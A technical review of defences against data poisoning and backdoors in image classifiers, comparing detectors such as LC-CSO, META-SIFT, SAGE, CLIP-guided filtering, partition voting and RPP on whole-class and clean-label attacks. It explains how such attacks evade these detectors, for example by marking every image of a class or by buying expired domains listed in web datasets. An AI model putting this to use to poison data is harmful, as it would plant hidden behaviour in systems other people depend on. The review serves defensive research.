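They tested every ordered pair of hidden and target classes in CIFAR-10, which gave 90 poisoned networks. Each time, they relabelled all the training images of the hidden class. They did the same with a ten-class subset of Tiny ImageNet. For each dataset, they also trained ten clean networks, each with one class left out. The attack success rate here is the share of new images from the hidden class that the network assigns to the target class.

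| Dataset | Attack success rate | Accuracy on known classes | Accuracy of clean networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 93.0% | 93.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet subset | 77.2% | 72.6% | 74.0% |

The attacker relabels every image of the hidden class, but the target class also keeps its own 5,000 images on CIFAR-10. Half of the target class is therefore clean, so this is not a whole-class attack. An ordinary accuracy test reveals little because it contains no images of the hidden class.

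The detector, LC-CSO, starts with 30 trusted images from each known class. For each class k, it learns which parts of the network's internal features matter. Keeping those parts should preserve the correct prediction, and keeping only the rest should destroy it. The average of the important features over the trusted images is μₖ. The detector then searches for an artificial input z that minimises

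C(z) + βH(z)

C(z) measures how closely the features of z match those of the known classes. It is the average, over all K classes, of the cosine similarity between the features of z and μₖ, with negative values counted as zero. H(z) is the entropy of the prediction, and β = 0.0005 sets its weight. A good solution therefore resembles none of the known classes, yet the network confidently assigns it to one of them.

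The search starts from 64 random points. The detector takes the result with the lowest C(z) among those that pass a confidence threshold, and flags the network if that value is low enough. The network's label for this input is the suspected target class. A clean network should have no such input, because any input it classifies confidently should share features with some known class.

Yang and colleagues compared LC-CSO with Neural Cleanse and MMBD, which searches for a label whose score can exceed all the others by an unusually large margin. They counted a detection as correct only if the method also named the right target class, so guessing would score well below 0.5.

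| Dataset | AUROC of LC-CSO | AUROC of Neural Cleanse | AUROC of MMBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Tiny ImageNet subset | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The older methods did badly, perhaps because no small pattern turns other images into the hidden class. LC-CSO did clearly better but still made many mistakes, and the figures are imprecise because each dataset had only ten clean networks. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.89 and did not depend heavily on β, falling to 0.85 without the entropy term and to 0.81 when β was 20 times the chosen value. Comparing z with individual trusted images instead of class averages lowered the AUROC to 0.84.

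The artificial inputs can also show what the attacker hid. The researchers built them from smooth waves and suppressed fine detail, which tends to look like noise. When the hidden class was airplanes, the inputs often contained crosses resembling a body and wings. Inputs built from other networks contained cat-like faces, deer-like antlers, green frog-like textures and triangular sails.

LC-CSO should also work on a class in which every image has a mark. The network would confidently classify images with the mark as "bird", but the 30 trusted birds would not have the features that the mark produces. LC-CSO also compares z with trusted images instead of comparing classes with one another, so altering several classes would not make any of them harder to detect. It would probably miss a swap of the bird and frog labels, because the features behind both labels would match trusted images of one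 class or the other. To catch the swap, the defender could check how the network classifies the 30 trusted birds.

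## Trusted examples, records of origin and certified limits

A few dozen trusted bird images can reveal poisoning among 5,000 suspect ones, as long as the trusted images come from outside the altered data. A developer who collected everything from the web or bought it from one supplier may have no such images. The developer could instead pick likely clean examples from the suspect dataset, pay people to check some, use a model trained on other data, or use records of where each example came from. Some defences have mathematical guarantees, but these hold only up to a certain amount of corruption.

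### How clean a trusted set must be

*META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) puts a few corrupt examples into the trusted sets of five defences. The frequency detector checks the frequency content of images for signs of poisoning, and MNTD checks networks for backdoors. Neural Cleanse and I-BAU repair a backdoored network by retraining it on trusted images, some with a reconstructed trigger. MW-Net uses trusted examples to set the weight of each training example.

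| Defence | Measure | Without the defence, or by guessing | With a clean trusted set | Corrupt trusted examples | With those examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | Poisoned images caught | 50% | 99.95% | 1 of 100 | 3.11% |
| MNTD | AUROC | 0.5 | 0.999 | 10 of 1,000 | 0.628 |
| Neural Cleanse | Attack success rate after repair | 97.4% | 18.8% | 30 of 1,000 | 62.7% |
| I-BAU | Attack success rate after repair | 97.4% | 12.6% | 8 of 1,000 | 81.8% |
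| MW-Net | Accuracy after training with 20% wrong labels | 70.0% | 91.2% | 20 of 100 | 81.8% |

The defences differ widely in how much corruption they tolerate in their trusted data. A single bad image made the frequency detector far worse than guessing, while MW-Net kept more than half of its benefit with a fifth of its trusted labels wrong. Zeng and colleagues suggest that I-BAU is more fragile than Neural Cleanse because it puts the reconstructed trigger on fewer trusted images, so corrupt images can more easily cancel the repair.

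If a defender draws the trusted set evenly from all classes of a dataset in which one class is wholly corrupt, the corrupt share of that set is 10% for CIFAR-10, 1% for CIFAR-100 and 0.1% for ImageNet. Four of the five defences failed at a corrupt share of 3% or less, so a trusted set drawn this way from CIFAR-10 would probably be useless to those four. A set of 1,000 ImageNet images would contain only one corrupt image, which some defences might tolerate. But that image would be the only trusted example of its class, so the mark would look normal in any comparison within the class.

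Zeng and colleagues tested whether people could screen images for poisoning. They gave 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images each, of which 100 were poisoned. The inspectors caught 91.7% of the images that had only a wrong label, and about 89% of those that had both a wrong label and an altered picture. They caught less than 14% of those that had an altered picture and a correct label. Flagging 10% of the images at random would have caught about 10%.

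So people could quickly spot swapped bird and frog labels, but they could not certify that a bird image has no faint mark. The study used only CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 pixels wide, and people might do better with larger ones.

### Picking a clean subset from suspect data

META-SIFT, the method that Zeng and colleagues propose, selects a trusted set from the suspect data automatically. A model trained only on clean examples should do badly on poisoned ones, because they have wrong labels or unfamiliar features. The method therefore looks for a subset B of the dataset that maximises

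Σ L(θ_B, z), summed over all examples z outside B

where θ_B stands for the parameters of a model trained on B, and L is the loss. B must contain the same number of examples from every class and at least half of the dataset.

There are too many possible splits to try them all, so the method gives each example a weight between 0 and 1, which a small network calculates from the example's loss. After one ordinary pass through the data, a second pass alternates between training the classifier on the weighted examples and adjusting the weights to increase the loss on the examples left out. The defender does this five times with different random seeds, each time scoring a randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred copy of every image. The images with the highest average weight in each class become the trusted set.

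On CIFAR-10, the defender selected 100 images per class. None of the 1,000 was poisoned in any of 12 attacks, even when the attacker had corrupted 40% of the target class. Older outlier scores did much worse. One measures distance from a class centre reconstructed from the trained network. When that score was used to select 100 images from the dog class in the Narcissus attack, all 100 were poisoned, although the attacker had altered only 10% of the dog images.

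META-SIFT needs more than half of each class to be clean. When attackers corrupted half of one target class, it chose 35% to 63% as many poisoned images as random selection would have. That is about 18 to 32 of the 100 images chosen from that class, or 2% to 3% of the whole trusted set, which is enough to severely weaken some of the defences in the table.

If every bird carries the mark, so do the 100 birds in the trusted set. A model trained on any half of the marked birds predicts the other half well, so no split of the class produces the high loss that the method is designed to detect. The images with the highest weights might even be those with the clearest mark, since the method tends to give low weights to examples with a high loss.

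Dropping the rule of equal numbers per class would not help. A model trained without birds never learns the label "bird", so its loss on birds is very high. A model trained without trucks has an equally high loss on trucks, even if every truck is clean, so high loss is not a reliable sign of poison. List-decodable learning has the same limit, since it also needs some clean examples in the data.

### A few examples verified as clean or poisoned

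An expert who inspects data closely may confirm that some examples are poisoned and others are clean. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds. Its default verified set for CIFAR-10 has only 22 images: two clean ones from each class and two poisoned ones.

SAGE first trains a feature extractor on CIFAR-100, a separate dataset, so that images with the same label get similar representations. It then gives each suspect image the score

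g = Σⱼ exp(τsⱼ)gⱼ ÷ Σⱼ exp(τsⱼ)

where sⱼ is the similarity between the suspect image and verified image j, and gⱼ is 1 if image j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The scale τ determines how much more the closest matches count than the rest. The defender removes every image that scores at least 0.5. Nothing in this step trains on the 22 verified images, so a model cannot overfit to them.

Han and colleagues tested SAGE on CIFAR-10 against three clean-label attacks, each designed to make the network misclassify one chosen image. On average, it found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images and removed 769 to 995 images in total. At most 5% of the attacks then succeeded, compared with up to 100% without a defence. SAGE was less effective against backdoors that marked 10% of a class. It cut the success rate of Narcissus from 91% to 13%, but three other backdoors still succeeded 27% to 46% of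 the time.

The verified clean images need to cover every class. When Han and colleagues chose them at random, SAGE removed about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images, compared with about 200 when they took equal numbers from each class. A whole-class attack makes equal coverage impossible, because the researchers draw their verified images from the suspect dataset, where the altered class has no clean images.

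The result then depends on whether the expert notices the mark. Suppose the defender verifies two images from each class, and both verified birds carry the mark. A third marked bird has a similarity of 0.7 to these two and 0.2 to the other 18 verified images. With τ = 13, roughly the value Han and colleagues report for their chosen extractor, the third bird scores 0.99 if the expert recognised both birds as poisoned. SAGE would probably then remove the entire class, which removes the poison but leaves the model with no birds to learn from. If the expert mistook both for clean, the third bird scores 0 and SAGE keeps all the birds.

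Even the score of 0.99 is weak evidence about the mark, because the extractor places birds near other birds and a clean bird could score almost as high. The score is also sensitive to τ. With the value of about 3.5 from another experiment in the same paper, the bird would score only 0.39 and stay in the dataset. Han and colleagues did not test what happens when a poisoned image is among those verified as clean.

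Clean bird images from outside the dataset would make the comparison fairer. SAGE scores each image against the verified set alone, so a corrupt majority in the class cannot shift the baseline. However, the mark would still have to change the features the extractor produces, and the features from an extractor trained to recognise objects in CIFAR-100 may hardly change when a single pixel is altered.

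### Borrowing a model trained on other data

CLIP, an openly available model trained on hundreds of millions of images with captions, can classify a photograph by comparing it with the names of the classes. It needs no training on the suspect dataset, so the dataset cannot corrupt what it has learned about the word "bird". Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, calculate

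S = −log(probability that CLIP gives to the supplied label)

for each image. A truck labelled "frog" gets a high score because CLIP gives the label "frog" a low probability.

A faintly marked bird that is still labelled "bird" gets a low suspicion score from CLIP, because the mark doesn't change what the image shows and the label still matches. Xu and colleagues catch such images with a second score, the suspect network's own loss after five passes through the data. An unusually low loss suggests that the network has learned a shortcut. Detecting clean-label attacks therefore depends on how quickly the network learns the mark, and neither score would catch a mark that is both faint and slow to learn.

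The defender suspects an image is poisoned if its CLIP score is in the top 10% of the dataset or its early loss is in the bottom 10%. An image counts as clean if its CLIP score is outside the top 20% and its early loss is outside the bottom 20%. The defender then retrains the network on the clean images while raising its loss on the supplied labels of the suspected images. A further loss term pulls the network's predictions for the suspected images towards CLIP's.

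Across 11 attacks on CIFAR-10, this defense reduced the average attack success rate from 97.2% to 0.2% and raised accuracy from 91.7% to 93.2%. The clean-label attacks had a "poison rate" of 50%, which must mean half of the target class.

A wholly marked class would be harder to repair, even if the network learned all 5,000 marked birds early. They would fill the bottom 10% exactly, leaving no birds in the clean group. Retraining would then push the network away from the label "bird" for these images, while the term based on CLIP's predictions would pull it back towards "bird". The term pushing it away has 50 times the weight of the other. In a half-marked class, the network can still learn from the clean birds what a bird looks like. Xu and colleagues did not test a class with no clean images.

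CLIP is much better suited to a complete swap of two labels, which defeats most of the detectors described so far. Every bird labelled "frog" and every frog labelled "bird" should get a high score. In CIFAR-10 these images make up 20% of the dataset, so a perfect ranking would keep them all out of the clean group but put only half of them in the suspicious group. Unlearning would also push the network away from "frog" for a picture of a bird, and CLIP's guidance would reinforce this by pulling it towards "bird".

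The outside model must have learned something about the classes. CLIP classifies 89.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly but only 13.4% of SVHN's house numbers, and on SVHN one relabelling attack still succeeded 100% of the time after the defence. In face recognition, where one user may supply a whole class, CLIP was probably not trained on photographs of that person, so it cannot verify that a photograph matches the name, though it could still detect a cat labelled as a person.

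The outside model may also have a backdoor. Xu and colleagues tested a CLIP model backdoored with the same trigger and target label as the suspect network, and the defence still cut the attack success rate to 0.1%. They attribute this to the trigger being simple enough for the suspect network's early loss to reveal it. The result may not hold for triggers that are slower to learn.

A defender without an outside model can still train a feature extractor without using the suspect labels. *Backdoor Defense through Self-Supervised and Generative Learning* (Sabolić, Grubišić and Šegvić, 2024) does this, then estimates how the representations of each class are distributed. The method looks for images that fit another class better than their own, or that lie outside the distribution of the whole dataset. The labels no longer influence the representations, but the description of the bird class still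 comes from images labelled "bird". If all of those images carry a mark, the description includes the mark's effect. If the labels of two classes were swapped, each class's description would fit the wrongly labelled images.

### Comparing data by source

Records of origin let a defender compare suppliers. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, group training examples by where they came from, such as a device or a user account. For each group, the defender trains one model with it and one without it, and discards the group if the model does better without it. This extends reject-on-negative-impact testing from single examples to whole sources. The combined effect of a source's examples is easier to measure than the effect of a single example, provided examples from the same source tend to be sound or corrupt together.

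Suppose ten suppliers each provide 500 bird images and one of them marks all its images. Only 10% of the class is corrupt, and the other nine suppliers provide a baseline. An attacker would have to control all ten suppliers to corrupt the whole class. So a developer can prevent many whole-class attacks, without detecting anything, by collecting each class from several independent sources.

Accuracy is as weak a test for backdoors here as it is for single examples. Comparing images from different sources, or their representations, might work better.

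If one supplier provides every example of a bird, removing that supplier's data removes the class and reduces accuracy on birds to zero. Accuracy was slightly above zero even on the noisy class that Yu and colleagues tested, so a corrupt supplier's data would appear slightly beneficial and the rule would keep it. To notice that the benefit is far too small, the defender would need trusted examples of birds, such as those in an independently collected test set.

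Baracaldo and colleagues also describe a version for defenders without trusted data. It splits the suspect dataset into training and evaluation parts, and when it tests a source, it also leaves that source's examples out of the evaluation. If one source supplies all the birds, no birds remain in the evaluation, so the comparison can measure only how the bird data affects the other nine classes. Removing a class usually makes the others slightly easier to classify, since the model can no longer mistake a plane for a bird. The rule might therefore reject an honest sole supplier as readily as a corrupt one.

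The records must also be accurate. One attacker could open ten accounts and appear as ten suppliers. A web address is not a reliable identity, because its owner can change. Han and colleagues cite research showing that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a web dataset such as LAION-400M by buying expired domains listed in it. Of about 400 million images, that is roughly 40,000, or eight times the number of training images in a CIFAR-10 class. Including a digital fingerprint of each original file in the record would let the developer detect later changes, but not changes the supplier made before the file was recorded.

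### Guarantees for a fixed number of changes

Some defences need no baseline because they limit how much any one example can affect the result. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2021) divide the training set into many separate parts and train one network on each. A fixed rule called a hash function assigns each example to a part using only the example itself, so adding or deleting one example affects only one part. The networks vote on every test input, and the added or deleted example can change only one of those votes.

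If the winning label has v₁ votes and the runner-up has v₂, one changed vote can reduce the lead by at most two. Ignoring ties, the prediction is therefore safe against any

r < (v₁ − v₂)/2

insertions or deletions. The guarantee covers every possible attack of that size, including backdoors, because it also applies to test inputs that carry a trigger. It does not identify the corrupt examples.

Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half of the test predictions against more than 500 inserted images on MNIST and against nine on CIFAR-10. Each class has about 6,000 images in MNIST and 5,000 in CIFAR-10, so an attack on a whole class is far outside both guarantees.

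Using more parts can't extend the guarantee to a whole-class attack when the classes are the same size. Suppose each class has m examples. A network that has seen no images labelled "bird" should never vote "bird", so at most m networks can vote for it. The same limit applies to every label, so no label can lead by more than m votes, and r is less than m/2. A whole-class attack changes m examples, at least twice as many as the guarantee can cover. This holds for every prediction, including those that don't involve the altered class.

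When classes differ in size, a certified limit can still protect predictions for common classes if an attacker alters every image of a rare one. Altering an image counts as one deletion and one insertion, because the hash function may assign the new version to a different part. If the rare class has 20 images, altering all of them can change up to 40 votes, which could reduce a lead by 80. A prediction for a common class with a lead of more than 80 votes is then safe, even from a trigger planted through the rare class. Predictions for the rare class itself have no such protection, since at most 20 networks were trained on images of it.

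### What RPP certifies

*RPP* describes a detector that offers guarantees about individual training images. The defender trains a network on the suspect data and adds random noise to an image a few times. For each noisy copy, the detector records the largest change in any label's predicted probability, then averages these changes across the copies. A small average suggests poison, because a strong trigger should keep the prediction stable.

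The alarm threshold comes from a trusted set of n clean images. The defender chooses a target α for the share of false alarms and sets the threshold near the lowest fraction α of the trusted scores. If the trusted images and the clean suspect images come from the same distribution, the chance of flagging a clean image is at most

α + 1/(n + 1)

With α = 0.05 and n = 100, this is about 6%. In the CIFAR-10 experiments with these settings, the detector flagged between 5.9% and 29.6% of clean images, depending on how unequal the class sizes were. A possible reason for the higher rates is that the network had trained on the suspect images but not on the trusted ones, so noise may have affected its predictions for the two groups differently.

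The other guarantee concerns the size of the mark. According to the theorem, the detector will catch a marked image if

‖δ‖ ≥ σ(Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(q))

Here ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The network gives the attacker's label to the marked image with probability p, and to a noisy, unmarked copy with probability at most q. ζ is an upper limit on the marked image's score, which the defender estimates with the alarm threshold. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The theorem also assumes that noise lowers the probability of the attacker's label for a marked image.

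However, the published proof establishes the converse of this claim, that if a marked image scores at most ζ, its mark must be at least this large. It does not prove that every mark of that size leads to a low score, so the evidence for detection comes from the experiments. With marks of size 0.8 or more, the detector caught between 90.4% and 99.9% of the poisoned CIFAR-10 images. With smaller marks and equal class sizes, it still caught 99.7%, though the attacker had to poison 10% of the data to make the backdoor effective.

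RPP scores each image separately and takes its threshold from trusted data, so a whole-class attack does not automatically hide the poisoned images. However, the mark has to survive the noise. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, noise with σ = 1 reduced the success rate of a patch trigger only from 100% to 77.4%. But if pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise that strong would almost always overwrite a single blue value set to zero. A network that relied on this pixel would change its prediction, and RPP would classify the marked bird as clean.

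The threshold might still work even if the trusted images came from the altered dataset. Suppose 10 of the 100 trusted images are marked birds, and marked birds always score lower than clean images. With α = 0.05, the threshold is the sixth-lowest trusted score, which comes from a marked bird, so the detector would flag about half of the marked birds in the dataset and no clean images. With α = 0.1, the threshold is the eleventh-lowest score, which comes from a clean image, so the detector would flag every marked bird. *RPP* does not test a contaminated trusted set.

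## Can a class-wide mark be told from a natural feature?

Suppose a defender compares 5,000 suspect bird photographs with trusted ones and finds that every suspect image has a blue value of zero at the same pixel. An attacker may have set that value, or the photographer's camera may have had a fault. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that, in general, a trigger cannot be distinguished from a feature already in the dataset without some assumption about the clean data or the attack.

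### Hats, tennis balls and antlers

Guarantees in robust statistics rely on a description of how the clean data is distributed, such as a bell curve. Nobody has such a description for photographs, so an unusual pattern in an image collection could be either poison or a rare natural feature.

Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat images in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to other images then made the trained network more likely to classify them as cats. This is a clean-label backdoor, but an honest collector could have gathered similar pictures, because people do photograph cats in hats.

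Their next example needs no change to the training data. ImageNet has a "tennis ball" class, and pasting a small tennis ball onto a picture of something else can make an ordinary network classify the picture as a tennis ball. Similarly, earlier researchers found that adding antlers to CIFAR-10 images makes a network more likely to classify them as deer.

The tennis ball is the weakest of these examples, because the altered picture does show a tennis ball. But a truck with antlers is not a deer, and a hat has nothing to do with being a cat. We can tell because we know what the words mean, and a detector that receives only pixels and labels doesn't have that information.

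If an attack adds hats to only some of the cat images in the training data, the other cat images still show that a hat isn't a defining trait of cats. But when every cat image has a hat and no image from another class does, the hat looks just like a defining trait.

### Four kinds of assumption

Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by their assumptions. The last column of the table shows how each assumption applies to a class in which every bird carries a mark.

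| Assumption | How it can fail | After a whole-class attack |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples have different learned representations | The attacker makes the representations similar | The class has no clean examples to differ from |
| The trigger has a known form, such as a small size | The attacker uses a large but natural-looking trigger, such as a hat | The assumption can still hold, because the defender can compare classes |
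| Training on poisoned examples does not improve accuracy on clean ones | Clean-label examples can improve it | The assumption may hold, but the suspect data contains no clean birds to test it on |
| The network can classify well using only features that more examples share than the attacker can alter | Many useful features are rare | The attacker has altered every example that has the features of a bird |

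Deep Partition Aggregation, the voting method with a certified limit, relies on the last assumption. Only the assumption about the trigger's form still largely holds in a whole-class attack, and natural features of the same form also satisfy it.

### Two identical datasets

Suppose two datasets match in every pixel and every label, but their 5,000 bird photographs were produced in different ways. The other 45,000 photographs, which show other things, are the same in both. In the first dataset, an attacker took ordinary bird photographs and set the blue value of the same pixel to zero in each. In the second, the bird photographs were taken with a camera that could not record blue at that pixel.

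A detector may use random numbers, so let q be the probability that it answers "attack". Its input is the same in both cases, so q is the same too. If the two cases are equally likely, the probability of a wrong answer is

½ × (1 − q) + ½ × q = ½

whatever q is. The defender can train networks, track losses or reconstruct triggers, but all of these start from the same data. Trusted photographs do not help to separate the two cases either, if the defender has the same ones in both.

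A detector can still use trusted photographs to identify the pixel as unusual and flag it in both datasets. It should flag both, because the two trained networks have the same weakness. A benchmark that scores detectors only on whether an attack took place would count the flag on the attacked dataset as correct and the other as a false alarm.

One reply is that accidents and attacks rarely produce identical data. A faulty camera would probably have photographed other things too, which would put the mark in other classes. A yellow square of the same size on every bird is also hard to explain as an accident. Bayes' rule shows how much such evidence is worth:

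odds of an attack after seeing the data = odds before × (chance that an attack produces this data ÷ chance that an accident does)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one supplier in 1,000 is an attacker and that every attacker uses a particular mark. If the mark also appears by accident in one honest class in 100, a class with the mark has only about a 9% probability of having been attacked. If it appears by accident in one honest class in a million, the probability is 99.9%. The data can therefore be strong evidence of an attack, but the defender needs another source to learn how often such marks appear by accident. An attacker can also choose a mark that often appears by accident.

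Detection can also fail when clean and poisoned data differ. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) consider a detector that knows the exact distribution of clean data but nothing about the attacker. They prove that if the number of possible examples is infinite, then for any such detector there is some combination of clean data and attack against which it does no better than guessing. This holds even if the clean and poisoned distributions barely overlap.

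Suppose, for example, that clean images are spread evenly over an enormous set, and the attacker draws poisoned images from a secret thousandth of it. The distributions overlap very little, but a sample from either looks like a random selection of images. The detector would have to see the same image more than once to notice that the attacker's set is smaller. For images with the size and colour depth of CIFAR-10, Pichler and colleagues calculate that a detector would need at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ training images to guarantee an error rate of 10%.

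This is a worst case, and a simple mark on every bird is much easier to find than a secret random set of images. Reliable detection is also possible under the theorem when poisoned examples could never occur in clean data and the set of possible examples is small enough. Pichler and colleagues conclude, as do Khaddaj and colleagues, that a useful detector must assume something about the data or the attacker.

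### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption that an attacker can't easily violate without weakening the attack. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an input, and its support as the set of training examples that have the property. Let g(k) be the network's average margin on examples with the feature when exactly k other examples with the feature are in the training set. The margin is the network's score for the supplied label minus its highest score for any other label. The strength of the feature is

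s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

which is the benefit of adding one more such example. Adding a picture of a rare dog breed helps a network recognise that breed, so the breed is a strong feature. Grass is a weak one.

The assumption is that a trigger with a support of p examples is stronger than every other feature with a support of that size. Strengths are compared at k = αp, where α is the fraction of the data in each training run. The argument for this assumption is that a working backdoor needs a low g(0) and a high g(p), so the trigger's strength must be high for some k in between, but that k need not be αp.

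To estimate strength, the researchers trained 100,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, which took about a day on 16 graphics processors. For each image z, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the margin on z from the list of images in the training set. The weight w_z(i) estimates how much image i raises the margin on z. The algorithm then looks for a set A of images that maximises

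Σ over z in A of [mean of w_z(i) for i in A − mean of w_z(i) for i outside A]

The method looks for a group of images that each help the network learn the others. If the trigger is strong enough and the linear formulas are accurate enough, the marked images are provably the best such group of size p.

Finding the best set exactly would take too long, and the defender doesn't know p. The algorithm therefore starts from random sets of ten sizes, from 10 to 5,120 images, and improves each one by swapping images in and out. It does this 1,000 times per size. Images that end up in many of the sets get high scores, and smaller sets count for more. The defender removes the top 10% of images and retrains.

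The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10. Inverse self-paced learning is an earlier method that assumes poisoned examples do not help the network classify clean ones.

| Attack and reported poison ratio | No defence | Spectral signatures | Inverse self-paced learning | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling, 1.5% | 87.9% | 73.8% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Relabelling, 5% | 96.4% | 95.4% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
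| Relabelling, other mark, 1.5% | 50.5% | 10.4% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Relabelling, other mark, 5% | 99.2% | 95.9% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| Clean-label, distorted images, 1.5% | 15.7% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Clean-label, distorted images, 5% | 58.6% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Clean-label, mark only, 5% | 26.1% | 9.2% | 9.9% | 3.6% |
| Clean-label, mark only, 10% | 50.6% | 24.7% | 26.1% | 3.4% |

The new method did clearly better than inverse self-paced learning only in the last two attacks. Accuracy on clean images fell from 86–87% to 83–85%, partly because the defence removes so many clean images.

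The 10% in the last row is probably a share of the class. If it were a share of the dataset, the attacker would have marked a whole class, and the results suggest otherwise. The undefended network had an accuracy of about 87%, so it had not lost a class. After the defender removed 5,000 images, accuracy was still 84.8%, so those images can't have been nearly all of one class.

### When the feature covers a whole class

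A feature's strength depends only on its support. If every bird carries the mark and nothing else does, "has the mark" and "is a bird" have the same support and so the same strength. The mark can't be stronger than every other feature with that support size, so the assumption fails.

We could treat features with the same support as one feature. At best, the algorithm would then find the 5,000 images labelled "bird", which the defender already knew from the labels. The result would not show whether the network relies on the mark or on feathers. Removing the top 10% of CIFAR-10 would delete the whole class.

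The algorithm might not even pick the right class. In the second attack in the table, the researchers marked 2,500 images, so a random half of the dataset contained about 1,250 of them. This was more than the network needed, so adding another marked image had almost no effect and the measured strength was close to zero. Even when the researchers used their knowledge of which images were marked, the estimated strengths separated marked from clean images with an AUROC of only 0.61. Training on random 30% samples, with about 750 marked images each, raised the AUROC to 0.99.

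After a whole-class attack on CIFAR-10, a random half of the training set would contain about 2,500 marked birds. If the mark is easy to learn, one more marked bird would add almost nothing to the network's ability to recognise birds, while one more truck might still help it recognise trucks. The clean truck class would then look stronger than the poisoned bird class. Sampling 15% of the training set would bring the number of marked birds back to about 750, but a defender would not know in advance which sample size to use.

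A defender could instead plot g(k) for each class and look for a class that the network learns from unusually few examples. Khaddaj and colleagues did not test this method. It would have the same limits as other comparisons of learning speed, and the attacker's dataset and the camera dataset would produce the same curve.

### Marks that contradict other labels

A large number of marked examples can also make detection easier. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) studies a defender who knows the family of possible patches, which are changes to an input that do not alter its true label, but not which one the attacker used. The defender trains a classifier to minimise the robust loss, which is the share of training examples that the classifier gets wrong under at least one patch in the family.

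Suppose an attacker adds marked stop signs labelled "speed limit". A robust classifier must recognise a genuine stop sign after any allowed patch, including the attacker's mark, so its predictions will differ from the labels on the attacker's examples. If there are many such examples, the robust loss stays high and the defender rejects the dataset. If the loss is low, the classifier resists the backdoor. Manoj and Blum prove that, with enough data, one of these two outcomes is very likely. The proof assumes that the defender can minimise the robust loss and that the classifier is not too complex for the amount of data. It does not automatically cover neural networks.

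Another experiment tested the idea with a neural network on MNIST, adding digits marked with an X and labelled "0". It used adversarial training, which trains the network on inputs altered to cause errors. The class contamination shares in the table are calculated from class size.

| Poisoning rate | Class contamination share | Robust loss in training | Attack success rate after adversarial training |
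|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.09 | 0% |
| 5% | about 35% | 0.13 | 0% |
| 15% | about 64% | 0.24 | 1% |
| 20% | about 72% | 0.27 | 0% |
| 30% | about 81% | 0.41 | 5% |

With ordinary training, the attack succeeded every time at all four nonzero rates. The robust loss rose roughly in line with the poisoning rate, even when most of the target class was corrupt. But the defender needs to know what loss is normal for clean data, and the difference between losses of 0.09 and 0.13 would be easy to miss.

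The contradiction comes from the classes that the marked images came from, so the target class doesn't need any clean examples. If every image labelled "frog" is a marked truck, the correctly labelled trucks still contradict those labels. There is no contradiction when every bird carries a mark and keeps its correct label. A classifier that recognises birds and ignores the mark then has a low robust loss, so the defender accepts the dataset.

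That may still be a good outcome. If the allowed changes include adding the mark to trucks and removing it from birds, adversarial training discourages the network from relying on the mark. This could repair the network without detecting anything, and it would work the same way on the camera dataset, though Manoj and Blum did not test this. The method works only because the defender has already decided that the mark is not part of what makes something a bird, which the data alone can't establish.

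Manoj and Blum also prove that, under their assumptions, filtering out poisoned examples and learning a robust classifier are nearly equivalent, since a solution to one leads to a solution to the other. One direction of the proof assumes that at most a third of the dataset is corrupt, and the other assumes at most a sixth. Their theory covers two-class problems with mislabelled poison. If the two classes are equal in size, altering all of one would corrupt half of the data, which is more than either limit allows.

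### A proof that effective poisoning is detectable

Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* that an attack that works must leave a detectable difference between the clean and poisoned datasets. This seems to contradict Khaddaj and colleagues' result.

The test uses conformal prediction, which gives each input a set of plausible labels instead of a single one. For each possible label, it measures how badly the input with that label fits a dataset. The label's p-value is the share of examples, including the new one, that fit at least as badly. The set contains every label with a p-value above a threshold r.

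An attack is effective on a marked input if two conditions hold:

- Relative to the clean dataset, the attacker's label has a p-value below r and below that of the true label.
- Relative to the poisoned dataset, the attacker's label has a p-value above r, and no other label does.

The clean prediction set then excludes the attacker's label, while the poisoned set contains only that label, so the two sets share no label. Esfandiari and colleagues show that such a disagreement would be rare if the datasets were independent and the order of the examples in each, including the test example, did not matter. At a threshold of 0.05, its probability would be at most 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%.

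The test therefore needs training data known to be clean. The experiments used the complete original training set. A defender with that much clean data could train on it directly, but the method is meant for datasets that were once clean and may have changed since, such as successive copies of Wikipedia. Esfandiari and colleagues leave open how much clean data the test needs.

With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and a threshold of 0.05, the test missed 1.4% of marked test images and flagged 1.6% of clean ones. It also flagged 9.8% of marked images when neither dataset contained any poison, apparently because no label fitted them well. Against a clean-label attack designed to make the network misclassify one chosen image, it missed 9% of the affected images and flagged 3% of the others.

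The formal definition of an effective attack requires a changed label, so it excludes a whole-class attack in which marked birds are still labelled "bird". The test might still work, because a network trained on the clean dataset should classify a marked truck as a truck, while one trained on the suspect dataset may classify it as a bird. The two networks may also disagree about an unmarked bird. But if the reference birds carry the mark too, both networks will make the same mistakes.

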